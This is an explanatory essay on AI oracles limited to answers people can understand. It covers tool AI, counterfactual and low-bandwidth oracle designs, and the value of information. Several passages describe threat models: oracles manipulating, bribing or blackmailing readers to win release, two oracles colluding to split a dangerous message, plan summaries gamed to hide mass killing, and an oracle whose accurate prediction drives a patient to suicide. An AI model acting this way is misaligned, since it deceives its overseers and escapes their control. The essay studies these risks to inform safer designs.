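# Truthful AI oracles limited to answers people can understand: what is lost on superhuman questions

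## Oracles, superhuman questions and four meanings of "comprehensible"

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. It does not trade shares, run laboratories or write to people on its own initiative, so it changes the world only when somebody reads an answer and acts on it. Many proposals for oracles also say that the people in charge should accept only answers they can understand. The usual objection is that an oracle with superhuman knowledge would be most useful on the questions people understand least, so this rule discards the answers people would want it for.

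How much is lost by limiting an oracle to answers people can understand depends on what "understand" means. It could mean grasping what an answer says, knowing that it is true, seeing why it is true, or foreseeing what will follow from acting on it, and a person can do each of these without being able to do the next.

### The oracle and its overseer

The name "oracle" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to *Oracle AI*, an entry by pedrochaves, Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala in the LessWrong forum's wiki. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) described an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions, and judged that it might be safer than an unrestricted system but could still be dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) argue in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that even a perfect box around the machine would let its answers out, and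 a skilled enough system could use them to trick, bribe or blackmail its readers. A more exact definition of an oracle is therefore an AI system whose only intended effect on the world is through its answers.

The overseer is the person or group who asks the question, judges the answer and decides what to do with it. The overseer might be one engineer or a finance ministry with hundreds of economists, and the ministry may easily understand an answer that baffles the engineer.

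Narrow oracles already exist. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) treats theorem provers and computer algebra systems, which do symbolic mathematics, as oracles for a single domain. Another example is the chess endgame tablebase, a database that gives the result of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces (about 424 trillion positions). It has no aims and answers only one type of question, but it does so better than any player could.

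A general oracle would take very different types of questions. pedrochaves and colleagues describe a taxonomy that separates a predictor, which gives probabilities for future data, from a question-answerer and from an advisor, which answers some version of "what ought we to do?". They consider an advisor no easier to build safely than an AI that shares human values, because advice depends on a view of what is worth wanting.

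### Truthful and forthcoming

Suppose that the builders of an oracle have made it truthful. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, give the term an exact meaning and set it beside honesty:

- Truthful: for every statement S, if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: for every statement S, if the system states S, then the system believes S.

We can test a system's truthfulness by comparing its statements with the world. Testing its honesty requires comparing them with its beliefs, and it is hard to identify what in a machine counts as a belief. A system that gains by saying something false can also stay honest by coming to believe it. Evans and colleagues therefore prefer truthfulness as a standard. A truthful system in their sense rarely states falsehoods, and it especially avoids negligent ones, meaning statements that AI of its time could have recognised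 as too likely to be false.

Both conditions forbid false statements but require no true ones, so a machine that never says anything satisfies them. Evans and colleagues draw an analogy with soundness and completeness in logic. A system of inference is sound if everything it derives is true, and complete if it can derive everything that is true. Truthfulness corresponds to soundness. An oracle that was also forthcoming would come close to completeness on whatever bears on the overseer's decision, and would mention the side effect that nobody asked about. Evans and colleagues place clarity, informativeness and the avoidance of misleading truths under "broad" truthfulness, which they want but consider too vague to enforce. The narrow standard allows a system to stay silent or leave things out.

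A participant in the online discussion *How might things change if we had an automatic, detailed rationale* gives the example of someone asking an oracle to design a microbe that makes healthy bacon. The oracle returns a genome and a document explaining how the microbe works and how good it is at making bacon. Even if every sentence of the document is true, the reader may still wonder what else the microbe will do.

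Follow-up questions help with this. Evans and colleagues propose asking a truthful system whether a trusted third party would judge its earlier statement misleading, a technique they call truthfulness amplification. A truthful system cannot answer "no" if the right answer is "yes", but it can decline to answer, which a sensible overseer would take as a warning. The technique works less well for specific hazards, since only someone who already suspects that the microbe affects soil bacteria would think to ask about it.

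All this assumes the overseer knows that the oracle is truthful. On ordinary questions, the overseer can learn this from the oracle's track record, but it is much less clear how to learn it on questions that people cannot answer themselves.

### Superhuman questions

A superhuman question is one that no person or team could answer reliably without the machine in the time available. A question that research groups would need thirty years to answer is therefore superhuman if the decision is due next month.

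Evans and colleagues compare people facing such a system to a hunter-gatherer who hears that birds evolved from dinosaurs, or that the galaxy holds hundreds of billions of stars. The hunter-gatherer can partly understand both claims because birds and stars are familiar, but lacks the fossils, the telescopes and the sciences that connect them to the claims, and can't make up for that by thinking carefully about the sentences.

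The comparison fits some superhuman questions but is misleading for others. A question is superhuman if people cannot find the answer, but they may still be able to judge an answer easily once they have it.

### Four demands

Someone who insists on comprehensible answers may be asking for any of four things. An answer is understandable if the overseer can grasp what it states, even without knowing why it is true. Its reasons are followable if the overseer can go through a justification step by step and see why the answer is true. It is checkable if the overseer can use a reliable procedure to establish that it is true, even without seeing why. Its consequences are foreseeable if the overseer can work out what will happen when somebody acts on it.

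An oracle asked to factor 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 might answer "193,707,721 times 761,838,257,287". A schoolchild can understand this answer, and one long multiplication shows whether it is right. The check is the same whether the oracle used a standard algorithm, an unknown one or luck. Computers can already factor numbers of this size, but no publicly known method can factor suitably chosen numbers of many hundreds of digits in practical time on existing computers. Checking the factors by multiplication is trivial even for those numbers. However, the check does not show what consequences the answer will have. A widely used form of encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring, so if the long number belongs to somebody's key, a true and fully checked answer lets others read their correspondence.

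A chess move is easy to understand, but the reasons for it can be much harder to follow. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a program that justifies a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves. That justification is a proof, and a good player can follow it. In one six-piece ending, though, the winning move is king to e6, and mate takes 262 moves against the best defence. With seven pieces, the longest forced mate takes 549 moves. People who have played through such wins report that a grandmaster understands the moves no better than a beginner does. A second program can still check the verdict by confirming that each entry in the tablebase, the database of solved endings, agrees with the entries one move later. The overseer ends up certain that king to e6 is the right move without understanding why.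 In positions that no tablebase covers, the usual evidence for a move is only that the program that chose it keeps winning.

People can sometimes be taught reasons that were at first opaque to them. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes an attempt to extract new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself. Four of the world's top grandmasters studied positions that illustrated the concepts, and all four then performed better than before. The sample is small, and better scores do not show that the players grasped everything the program computes, but the result is evidence against the idea that people can never learn to follow what they cannot follow today.

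The reasons for an answer also differ from an account of how the machine reached it, and arguments about explanation often confuse the two. Yampolskiy's queen sacrifice example is about reasons. His other main example, a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages based on a hundred facts about the applicant, is about how the machine works. He argues that a report of all hundred features and their weights would be accurate but useless, while a report of the top two would be readable but inaccurate, since the other ninety-eight also contributed. Similarly, *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) offers a proof that an AI performing well in a complex environment cannot have explanations that are both interpretable and completely faithful to its behaviour. Because interpretability is hard to treat directly in mathematics, the proof is about short explanations. The paper recommends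 giving up complete faithfulness. That is a loss for the mortgage applicant, who is disputing the lender's procedure, but not for someone who wants to know whether two numbers multiply to a third.

A machine-checked proof takes the separation further. A proof checker is a program that tests every step of a formal proof against fixed rules of inference, and it can approve a proof far too long for anyone to read. *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an unfinished dialogue by Yudkowsky, describes an oracle that uses such a checker. People choose a theorem in advance, stated in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard foundation for mathematics. The oracle sends its proof to the checker, the checker outputs a 0 or a 1, and thermite then destroys it. No human sees any of the proof. The sceptical speaker agrees that this might work as a safety measure, but objects that it is "now useless", because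 the hard part in his own field is thinking up the theorems. The overseer of such a system can be confident of a result without having any reasons for it that they can follow. That confidence depends on the checker being correct and on the formal statement meaning what the overseer thinks it means.

Economic policy is almost the opposite case. "Raise the fuel tax by a fifth and return the money equally to every household" is clear to any voter, and the argument for it may be easy to follow. But it is very hard to establish whether it is the best policy on offer, even afterwards. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe the same difficulty for an oracle asked which of several research projects will succeed. If only the oracle's choice is funded, there is nothing to compare it with. They suggest funding a second project at random and rewarding the oracle for the difference between the two results. A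 country mostly can't do the same with tax policy, because it has only one tax system.

Economic forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrate this with 26 imaginary companies and a small neural network that predicts their profits. If nobody sees the forecast, a company earns what it would have earned anyway. If the forecast is public, the company earns 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of the forecast, so a company that would have earned 6 earns 7.8 when the public forecast is 6. The network learned only from the hidden forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on the public ones.

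Shortening the answers does not solve the problem. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, one speaker proposes limiting the oracle to a few bits, enough to indicate which of two policies is better. Such an answer is easy to understand, but the other speaker asks how anyone could trust it.

| Answer | Can the overseer understand the statement? | Follow the reasons? | Check the truth? | Foresee the consequences? |
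|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factors of a huge number | Yes | Yes for why they are factors; perhaps not for how the oracle found them | Yes, by multiplication | Depends on what the number protects |
| Strong chess move | Yes | Often not | Sometimes, by a short forced win or a tablebase | Only a few moves ahead |
| Machine-checked proof | Yes, if people chose the theorem | Often not | Yes, with a sound checker | Depends on the use of the theorem |
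| Economic policy | Yes | In part | Rarely, and late | Poorly |

Every answer in the table passes the test of an understandable statement, but the test does rule out some answers. The bacon microbe fails it because an overseer can copy out the genome and order it from a laboratory without understanding what organism the letters describe.

### What each demand keeps out

The dispute over comprehensible answers therefore needs a more exact question: which useful answers does each demand remove, and what does it protect against?

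Requiring statements that people can understand protects them from acting on something they have misread, but it rules out answers in terms that have no human equivalent and answers too large to take in. Requiring reasons that people can follow would rule out the king move and the unread proof, although both are correct beyond reasonable doubt, but it would let the overseer spot a false premise or notice that the argument depends on a condition that no longer holds. Yampolskiy doubts how much this protects people, since an advanced system could tailor a believable lie to the limits of a particular reader.

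Requiring answers to be checkable protects against falsehoods from any source, including honest error, so it matters less whether the oracle is truthful. But the requirement excludes most policy advice and any forecast that can't be checked until after the decision. It also doesn't stop a true answer from doing harm. To prevent that, the overseer must be able to foresee the answer's consequences. A strict version of this second requirement would exclude a great many answers, because people can rarely foresee the consequences of even their own discoveries.

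Supporters of the restriction think that an overseer who acts on answers without being able to judge them has handed the decision to the machine, when the purpose of an oracle was to keep that decision with people.

Opponents of limiting an oracle to comprehensible answers argue that people would build one because their own understanding was insufficient, so the limit would leave them with little they didn't already have. Patients, for example, benefit from medicines whose workings they could not explain.

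## Why oracle and tool AI proposals ask for answers people can follow

Oracle designers care whether people can follow an oracle's answers because a capable machine could do harm through its answers alone. Besides tricks, bribes and blackmail, Armstrong and O'Rourke take two worries from the 2012 paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, that the machine might pretend to be benevolent and that its answers might subtly change the world in ways that lead to its release.

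Nobody knows how likely this is. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention informal games in which one person plays the oracle and tries to persuade another to release it. The person playing the oracle won surprisingly often, but this is weak evidence because both players were human and knew it was a game.

Designers can respond to the threat in two opposite ways. They can have the machine show more of its reasoning, so that a person can spot a bad answer before acting on it, or they can limit how much it outputs, so that an answer has little room for a trick.

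### Tool AI

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which Karnofsky wrote in 2012, makes the best-known case for having an AI show more, and proposes what he called tool AI. He was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and was explaining why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Singularity Institute. The institute expected somebody to build an AI far more capable than people, and thought it crucial to give that AI goals compatible with what people want. Karnofsky thought that even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument that the goals were safe, the chance of disaster would be more than 90 per cent. His reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

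He modelled his alternative on Google Maps, which scores possible routes for distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route changes a setting and looks at another. In general terms, a tool receives a fixed set of data, D, and a parameter, P, which measures whatever the user wants more of. It differs from an agent only in its last step:

- A tool works out which action would maximise P, given D, and then summarises the calculation for the user: what the action is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions would score well.
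- An agent works out which action would maximise P, given D, and then carries it out.

The proposal therefore asks that users be able to foresee an action's consequences, which the summary is supposed to describe, and to follow the machine's reasoning, into which Karnofsky promises "transparent views". He did not expect users to be on guard against lies, because a tool is told only to calculate and summarise, not to bring anything about in the world, and so in his view has no motive to deceive. It may still misinterpret a question and rank the wrong action first, and the user is there to catch such mistakes.

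He also answered people who doubted that such a machine could remain a tool. If it had to improve its own code, it could do so for a set number of rounds and then stop, leaving its users with a better tool. If it needed more data, it could tell them what to collect and why.

### The summary problem

This design depends entirely on the machine's ability to summarise a plan. In *Tools versus agents*, also from 2012, Armstrong argued that nearly all of the difficulty lies in this step.

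In an optimistic scenario, a superintelligent tool asked how to prevent human suffering would return two plans: kill all humans, or cure every disease and make everyone young and immortal. An agent would kill everyone, while a person reading the list would choose the cure. Armstrong thought a real list would more likely give many ways of killing everyone, then many ways of lobotomising everyone, and might never reach a plan that anybody wants. Even that list would be useful, because the builders would see that they had specified the goal badly and could try again.

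Real plans, however, would not come labelled "kill all humans". They would consist of steps such as running a certain algorithm, funding a certain laboratory and emailing a certain politician, or simply of a long series of commands to type. The overseer cannot see where the steps lead and has to choose by the summary, so the builders must tell the machine what counts as a good summary. Suppose they decide that a summary is good if people in the future would agree that it was good. Depending on how the machine interprets "agree", Armstrong's three plans could all come out on top:

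| What the plan does | What the overseer reads | Why it meets the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Kills everyone | "Cure all humans" | Nobody is left to disagree |
| Lobotomises everyone | "Cure all humans" | Nobody is able to disagree |
| Turns the tool into an agent that takes over the world and rewires people's minds | "Cure all humans and give them each a pony" | Everybody agrees |

An overseer who asked only for understandable statements would accept all three summaries. A truthful machine could not print these summaries, since killing people does not cure them, but it could still state that "after this plan, no human being will suffer from any disease", which would be true because everyone would be dead.

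The builders could instead define a good summary by listing what it has to report, without reference to anyone's reaction. The safety of the arrangement then depends on the list. If they forget to include human autonomy, a plan that destroys it may look as good in its summary as one that doesn't.

They also cannot choose a criterion by comparing sample summaries, because nobody can judge a summary without knowing the plan behind it. They could train the machine on toy problems where people do know the plan, but accuracy there would not guarantee accuracy on plans that alter humanity's whole future. Armstrong fell back on spot checks, which he thought were better than nothing. Describing a very unfamiliar future in terms people can understand also takes a good deal of intelligence, so the program that writes the summaries would need to be watched as closely as the program that makes the plans.

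Armstrong did find one protection in having people carry out the steps. A plan that began with killing one person and then another would fail, because people would become suspicious and stop. But the plans that succeed would then be the ones people don't want to stop until it is too late. He concluded that a tool would be slightly safer than an agent.

Some commenters on *Tools versus agents* thought it criticized a different kind of machine from the one Karnofsky meant. One wrote that Karnofsky had in mind a less powerful system whose stored knowledge people could read, and that simpler AIs could help people monitor more complex ones. Another said that nobody can make sense of every number in a spam filter, but programmers know why the method works and what to adjust. A third replied that nearly all the other methods then available were more opaque than a simple spam filter. Companies have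 since built large neural networks that are even more opaque, which weakens the comparison with ordinary software.

A better defence, made by one commenter, is that a tool is not optimising to bring about a high value of P, the measure used to score plans. It only reports which plans would score highest. This holds for driving routes, because Google Maps can score a route without accounting for the driver's reaction. It is less clear for a plan to end disease, which works only if people adopt it and see it through. If the score accounts for whether they will, persuasive wording raises it, and a search for high-scoring plans will favour seductive ones. If it doesn't, the tool may recommend plans that nobody would follow.

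### What happens when the plan has to be understandable

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky responded for the Singularity Institute. He called the proposed machine a planning oracle and said it had its own hidden dangers, which appear when somebody tries to write "describe the consequences to the user" as mathematics. A literal version would model the user and the universe, predict how closely the user's beliefs would match the universe after each possible explanation, and select an explanation on that basis. Such a machine would choose its words for their effect on a person's mind, although tool AI was supposed to have no such aim.

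Google Maps is also a poor guide to how a more capable planner would work. Yudkowsky's example is the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took fifteen years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another fifteen to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. They found those solutions by studying the structure of the puzzle and writing a program that searches differently from a human brain. No one could have found them just by thinking ahead. A planner that did better than people on hard problems would have to do original research of this kind, and the reasons for its plans would include how the programs it had written for itself work.

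The result would then be hard to explain, even for a machine that was trying to help. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, might show that you must move a pawn or lose the game. The full explanation is a tree of billions of possible continuations, each ending in a position that the program rates by a formula. Similarly, the oracle might give a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, but biologists could not confirm by reasoning that the protein will fold as predicted. Yudkowsky treats both as answers that people would have to take on faith. That seems too strong for the protein, because a laboratory could make it and measure its shape even if nobody could follow the reasons for the answer.

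He supposes that after a dozen such answers, the overseers would add to the machine's objective a requirement that the plan be understandable. He then adapts an example from the commenter Viliam_Bur in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The oracle replies that the patient will soon die, that nothing can prevent it, and that this report is 99.999 per cent reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The disease is gone at no cost, and the patient understood the prediction, which came true.

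The builders of that oracle rewarded it for accurate predictions that people understand. Rewarding it for good outcomes instead would remove this fault but introduce another, because the machine might say something false whenever believing it would lead people to bring about a good outcome.

In the discussion *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, a defender of tool AI replied that the oracle in the example is still an agent in spirit. They said a tool would find the answer and present it in separate steps, so that no part of the program chooses a presentation to make the answer come true. They admitted that adding such details made it less likely that most powerful AIs would be tools.

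The separation seems to deal with the patient's case, but it helps little with Deep Blue's. A program that reports its search without regard to the reader will print billions of positions. To pick out the ten worth seeing, it needs some model of how the reader will interpret them, so it is again choosing its explanation for its effect on the reader.

A commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* says the danger comes from people following big, complicated plans for something important without really understanding them. The commenter thinks that most of the benefit of a very capable AI would come from the same plans. If that is right, overseers who insist on reasons they can follow would avoid the danger but also lose most of the benefit. Yudkowsky went further in 2022, claiming that no plan people can check would be powerful enough to save the world.

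### Oracles with nothing to gain from persuasion

Bostrom returned to oracles in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the summary in Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), he noted that oracles are easy to box, and that people can check some answers easily and could verify a random sample of others with more effort. But an oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy, useless questions, or change the world to make it simpler to predict. People who followed the reasons for each answer might not notice either problem, since every answer could be correct.

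In 2017, Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed oracle designs meant to remove the motive for manipulation instead of helping the reader detect it. They assume that at least one possible output would lead to the oracle's release and that release brings the highest possible reward, so any sufficiently intelligent oracle will choose such an output. The builders could switch the oracle off before anyone reads the answer, so that it never benefits from a reader's reaction, but this alone would also leave it with no reason to give a useful answer.

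A low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of answers that its builders consider safe. The list might contain just "yes" and "no", or every message shorter than the shortest one they think could do harm. An overseer could supply a list of companies and ask which one's shares will do best over the next week. After that week, the overseer rewards the oracle according to how well its choice did, and the episode ends. The oracle must aim to maximize only that one reward. If it also aimed for later rewards, it could spread a dangerous message across several individually harmless answers.

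Two separate oracles could do the same thing. Suppose the builders are confident that any five-bit message is safe, but the question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. This works if they can check the first half and reward the first oracle before they run the second. If they can judge only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both gain if the message gets them released.

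People can always understand what a low-bandwidth oracle says, but five bits leave no room for reasons. Karnofsky was relying on people being able to follow the reasons for an answer, which this design gives up. It also cannot deliver a proof, a genome or the text of a treaty. Because people always see its answer, it is unsuitable for questions like the public profit forecasts, where the answer changes the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke would use it only for questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle says anything.

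The counterfactual oracle can give answers of any length. Occasionally, at random, an automatic system hides the answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. The system then waits for the actual outcome, compares it with the hidden answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. Because the oracle can't earn a reward when people read its answer, it gains nothing by influencing them.

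Say that the overseer wants to know a quantity F, that the oracle answers with a number o, and that an erasure happens with probability p. The reward is −(F − o)² if there is an erasure and 0 if there is not. Write m for the average value of F, and v for its variance, in the cases where an erasure happens. The expected reward is then

−p × (v + (m − o)²).

The oracle cannot change v or m, because nobody reads o in those cases. All it can do is make the last term zero by answering m. So its best policy is to predict what would happen if nobody saw the prediction.

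An oracle of this kind predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer. For tomorrow's weather, this is the same as predicting what will happen. The two predictions differ for a company whose profits respond to a published forecast, which is why the network in the experiment was accurate only when nobody saw its forecasts. The oracle also cannot predict what will happen once people act on its answer, which is what an overseer worried about consequences most wants to know.

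The automatic system also has to be able to score the hidden answers. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, people must test the treatment after an erasure, without knowing what the oracle said, or the oracle is not rewarded for getting it right. To score an answer about a tax reform, a government would have to be prepared to enact the reform without having read the answer. The system could not score an answer about the year 2100 until then. After an erasure, the overseers also must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer.

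The two designs deal with manipulation as long as every answer on the list is safe and nothing can tamper with the automatic marking. But users could still receive a correct answer that is dangerous to act on, with no warning of the danger.

A commenter on *Tools versus agents* proposed also limiting the oracle's inputs. It would receive only a set of axioms and a mathematical statement, look for a proof or disproof, and reset after each problem, so that it never learned enough about the world to influence it. Another commenter replied that pure mathematics is useful but would not change the world. Adding physics would let the oracle solve engineering problems, and adding enough knowledge about the earth and human beings could make it dangerous again.

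### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues revived the idea of an AI without goals of its own in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their Scientist AI would explain the world from observations instead of acting in it. It has a world model that generates theories that could account for the data, and a second component that uses those theories to answer questions. Both represent uncertainty, so that the system does not state a doubtful conclusion with full confidence.

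The proposal shares Karnofsky's hope that a machine can inform people without pursuing goals of its own, and its emphasis on explanation suggests that the machine should give reasons people can follow. It is meant to protect people from agents that acquire unintended goals and from overconfident predictions. Scientific theories are easier to inspect than a bare recommendation, but only if they use concepts people understand, and a theory can predict well without doing so.

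Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the system as a guardrail for other AIs. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. Because nobody has to follow an explanation, the guardrail could keep up with a fast agent, but people would be relying on the estimate itself.

### The time it takes to read an answer

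Relying on a human reader takes time, which limits how much a faster AI can speed up the whole process. Gwern makes this point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, even an infinitely fast program can only double the firm's speed. In general, if people take up a share h of the total time, a faster machine can speed up the whole process by at most a factor of 1/h.

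Human review takes up a larger share of the total time as the machine improves. If a team spends ninety days designing a factory and ten days reviewing the design, an oracle that produces the design in one day cuts the total from 100 days to 11. After that, a better oracle can save at most one more day, so the team can go much faster only by cutting the review. Trading is an extreme case of how much delay can matter, though. A government that takes a year over a tax reform loses little by spending a month on the reasons for it.

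Human review can also make the results worse. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves that several programs suggested. According to Gwern, from around 2007 human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, decided more and more games. Chess players could discover this because every game has a result. People reviewing policy advice would find it much harder to tell whether they were improving it.

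Gwern expects users to stop checking a machine as they come to trust it. A system administrator who commented on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* describes routinely letting a program act with as little human input as possible once it answers a question reliably. Yudkowsky adds that most software has always acted without human approval. A car, for example, adjusts its fuel mixture automatically, because consulting the driver would be more trouble than it was worth.

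Karnofsky had already heard the objection that people would build agents in a race for power. He replied that anyone reckless enough to do so would be unlikely to use the Singularity Institute's safety theory either, so the remedy was to stop people from launching unsafe agents. That may be true, but the value of a tool then depends on someone enforcing that restriction.

In the forum post *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*, Steve argued that oracles would make a safety agreement easier to enforce. He thought people would eventually need such an agreement because, whatever safe design they settle on, somebody will be able to build a more powerful and less safe one. A rule that the most general AIs may only put pixels on a screen is simple, and outside auditors might be able to verify compliance, whereas a limit on how much an agent may affect the world would be blurry. If the permitted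 oracles were too weak, people could ask them for help in designing better ones. Steve had low confidence in these arguments, and in 2022 he added a note that the post no longer reflected his thinking.

According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, AI companies are trying to make their systems act more like agents because it makes business sense and users want it. Even if everyone kept to oracles, a problem raised by a commenter on Steve's post would remain: people can technically stay in the loop without making much difference in practice. For example, an overseer could follow the rule about pixels while approving every answer unread.

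## What a restricted answer is worth to someone who must decide

An overseer who approves all answers without reading them loses nothing if the answers are all true and the questions were the right ones. We can use decision theory to calculate how much an answer improves a decision, and so how much is lost when a rule blocks some answers.

### The value of information

The value of information is the payoff a person can expect when acting on an answer, minus the payoff they could expect without it. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, worked out this definition in a 1966 paper that Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. His example is a company bidding for a contract without knowing what the work will cost or what the lowest rival bid will be. The cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The lowest rival bid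 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The company's best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Howard then imagines a clairvoyant who reveals one or both of these unknowns before the company bids.

| What the clairvoyant reveals | Expected profit | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27/96 | 0 |
| The company's own cost | 28/96 | 1/96 |
| The lowest rival bid | 54/96 | 27/96 |
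| Both | 56/96 | 29/96 |

Knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost, even though the range of rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of costs. A company that knows the rival bid can bid just below it and win, or stay out if the price is too low. Knowing the cost only moves the company's bid up or down a little. An answer has value only if it could change what somebody does, so leaving out one fact can hurt an oracle's user far more than leaving out most of what the oracle knows.

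Howard used the clairvoyant's price as an upper limit on what any real source of information could be worth. Real sources are worth less because of chance or what he called "incompetence or mendacity". A truthful oracle with superhuman knowledge would be worth nearly as much as the clairvoyant if its answers were unrestricted.

### When a coarser answer costs nothing

Limiting an oracle's answers makes them coarser than its knowledge. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the mathematician David Blackwell studied how this affects decisions. He compared sources of information of any kind, which he called experiments. An experiment can be written as a matrix P, with a row for each state of the world and a column for each possible report. Each entry is the probability of that report in that state.

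Suppose someone coarsens the reports by merging some of them or adding random noise, without observing the world again. A second matrix, M, gives the probability that each original report becomes each coarser one. The decision-maker then receives the experiment Q = PM.

Coarsening never helps a person who decides alone. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) gives the proof. Let D be the person's rule for acting on the coarse reports. Someone with the original reports could coarsen them using M and then apply D. They would get the same expected result in every state of the world, because P(MD) = (PM)D = QD. So they can do at least as well as the person with the coarse reports, and they may find a better rule.

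The converse is harder to prove. If Q is not a coarsened version of P, then Q is the better source for at least one decision. Blackwell proved this in 1951 for worlds with two possible states. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he credits Sherman and Stein with extending the result to all experiments with a finite number of outcomes, and then removes that limit.

Two restrictions on an oracle often have no fixed ranking. One oracle might say only whether the best treatment is a drug or an operation, and another only whether that treatment is cheap or expensive. Neither answer can be worked out from the other, so each oracle is more useful to some people. A rule that allows only understandable answers and a rule that allows only checkable ones may also have no fixed ranking, in which case the decision determines which rule loses less useful information.

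Coarsening an answer sometimes makes the user's decision no worse. A person choosing among n options needs to know only which one to choose, and log₂(n) bits are enough to tell them. Twenty bits can pick out one option in about a million. The oracle may have compared the options in enormous detail, but a user who received all that detail would still choose the same one. The low-bandwidth oracle, with its five bits, therefore loses nothing on a choice among up to 32 options, provided that the user can carry out every option and the oracle has accurate information about what the user wants.

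Even when an answer is too coarse to identify the best option, the loss may be small. Suppose a doctor must set a dose between 0 and 1, the best dose is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, and the harm is the square of the distance from the best dose. Without advice, the doctor gives 0.5, and the expected harm is 1/12. An oracle that answers only "upper half" or "lower half" cuts this to 1/48. A three-bit answer, which identifies the eighth of the range that contains the best dose, cuts it to 1/768, removing more than 98 per cent of the original harm. Coarse advice helps this much because doses close to the best one do little harm. Rice (1974), in a thesis that Howard supervised, likewise concluded that a finer scale is always better but that the expected loss from a rough one is very small.

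Blackwell's result covers only a person who decides alone. When an opponent reacts to the information, having more of it can leave the person worse off. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a defender may guess which of two equally likely states is true, or decline to guess. A wrong guess pays −10, so a defender without help declines. The attacker makes the move that works best against someone who declines, and the defender gets 3. If an AI privately tells the defender the true state, the defender guesses correctly, but the attacker knows about the AI and switches to the other move, so the defender gets only 2.

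In another of their games, both sides can read the AI's advice. If the AI reveals everything, the defender gains nothing, because the attacker gains as much from the advice. If the AI stays vague in the two states where the attacker would benefit from knowing, the defender's expected payoff rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Restricting the AI's answers can therefore help the user in a conflict, even if the user would have understood all of them.

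### Eight treatments

A single medical decision is enough to compare the main restrictions. A doctor has eight treatments for a disease, and exactly one will work for this patient. That treatment has a payoff of 1 and the others 0. The doctor has no idea which one will work, so a guess has an expected payoff of 1/8, or 0.125. A trusted oracle can name the right treatment in three bits. This raises the payoff to 1, so the oracle's answer is worth 0.875.

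Every bit matters in this problem because a near miss earns a payoff of zero. One bit raises the expected payoff to 0.25 and two bits raise it to 0.5, so half of the final payoff depends on the third. In the dose problem, the first bit produced most of the gain.

Now suppose that only six of the eight treatments can be described to the doctor. The other two might involve a procedure for which medicine has no words, so that "number seven" would mean nothing to anyone who had to carry it out. When the best treatment is one of those two, the oracle names the best of the other six, and suppose that this one has a payoff of 0.6. The expected payoff is

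6/8 × 1 + 2/8 × 0.6 = 0.90.

The requirement that answers be understandable therefore lowers the expected payoff by 0.10. In general, it lowers it by u × (1 − r), where u is the chance that the best option cannot be described and r is the payoff from the best option that can. Much of the dispute over understandable answers is about these two numbers. Someone who thinks that most superhuman answers will be impossible to describe, and that the best describable options will be poor substitutes, might put u at 0.9 and r at 0.1, which would make the expected payoff only 0.19.

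Some of this loss may be avoidable. If a pharmacist has already prepared all eight treatments in numbered bottles, the doctor can give the patient number seven without knowing what is in it. In that case the loss comes from a rule against using treatments that nobody understands, and the overseer could relax that rule. But if someone has to understand the treatment in order to make it, relaxing the rule would not help.

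A stricter rule would require the oracle to stay silent unless the doctor can check its reasons. Suppose that all eight treatments are describable again, that the reasons can be checked in 40 per cent of cases, and that this has nothing to do with which treatment is best. When the oracle is silent, the doctor has to guess. The expected payoff is

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.125 = 0.475.

| What the doctor receives | Expected payoff | Payoff from guessing | Value of the answers |
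|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted answer, with no restriction | 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| The best treatment that can be described | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Only answers with reasons the doctor can check | 0.475 | 0.125 | 0.35 |

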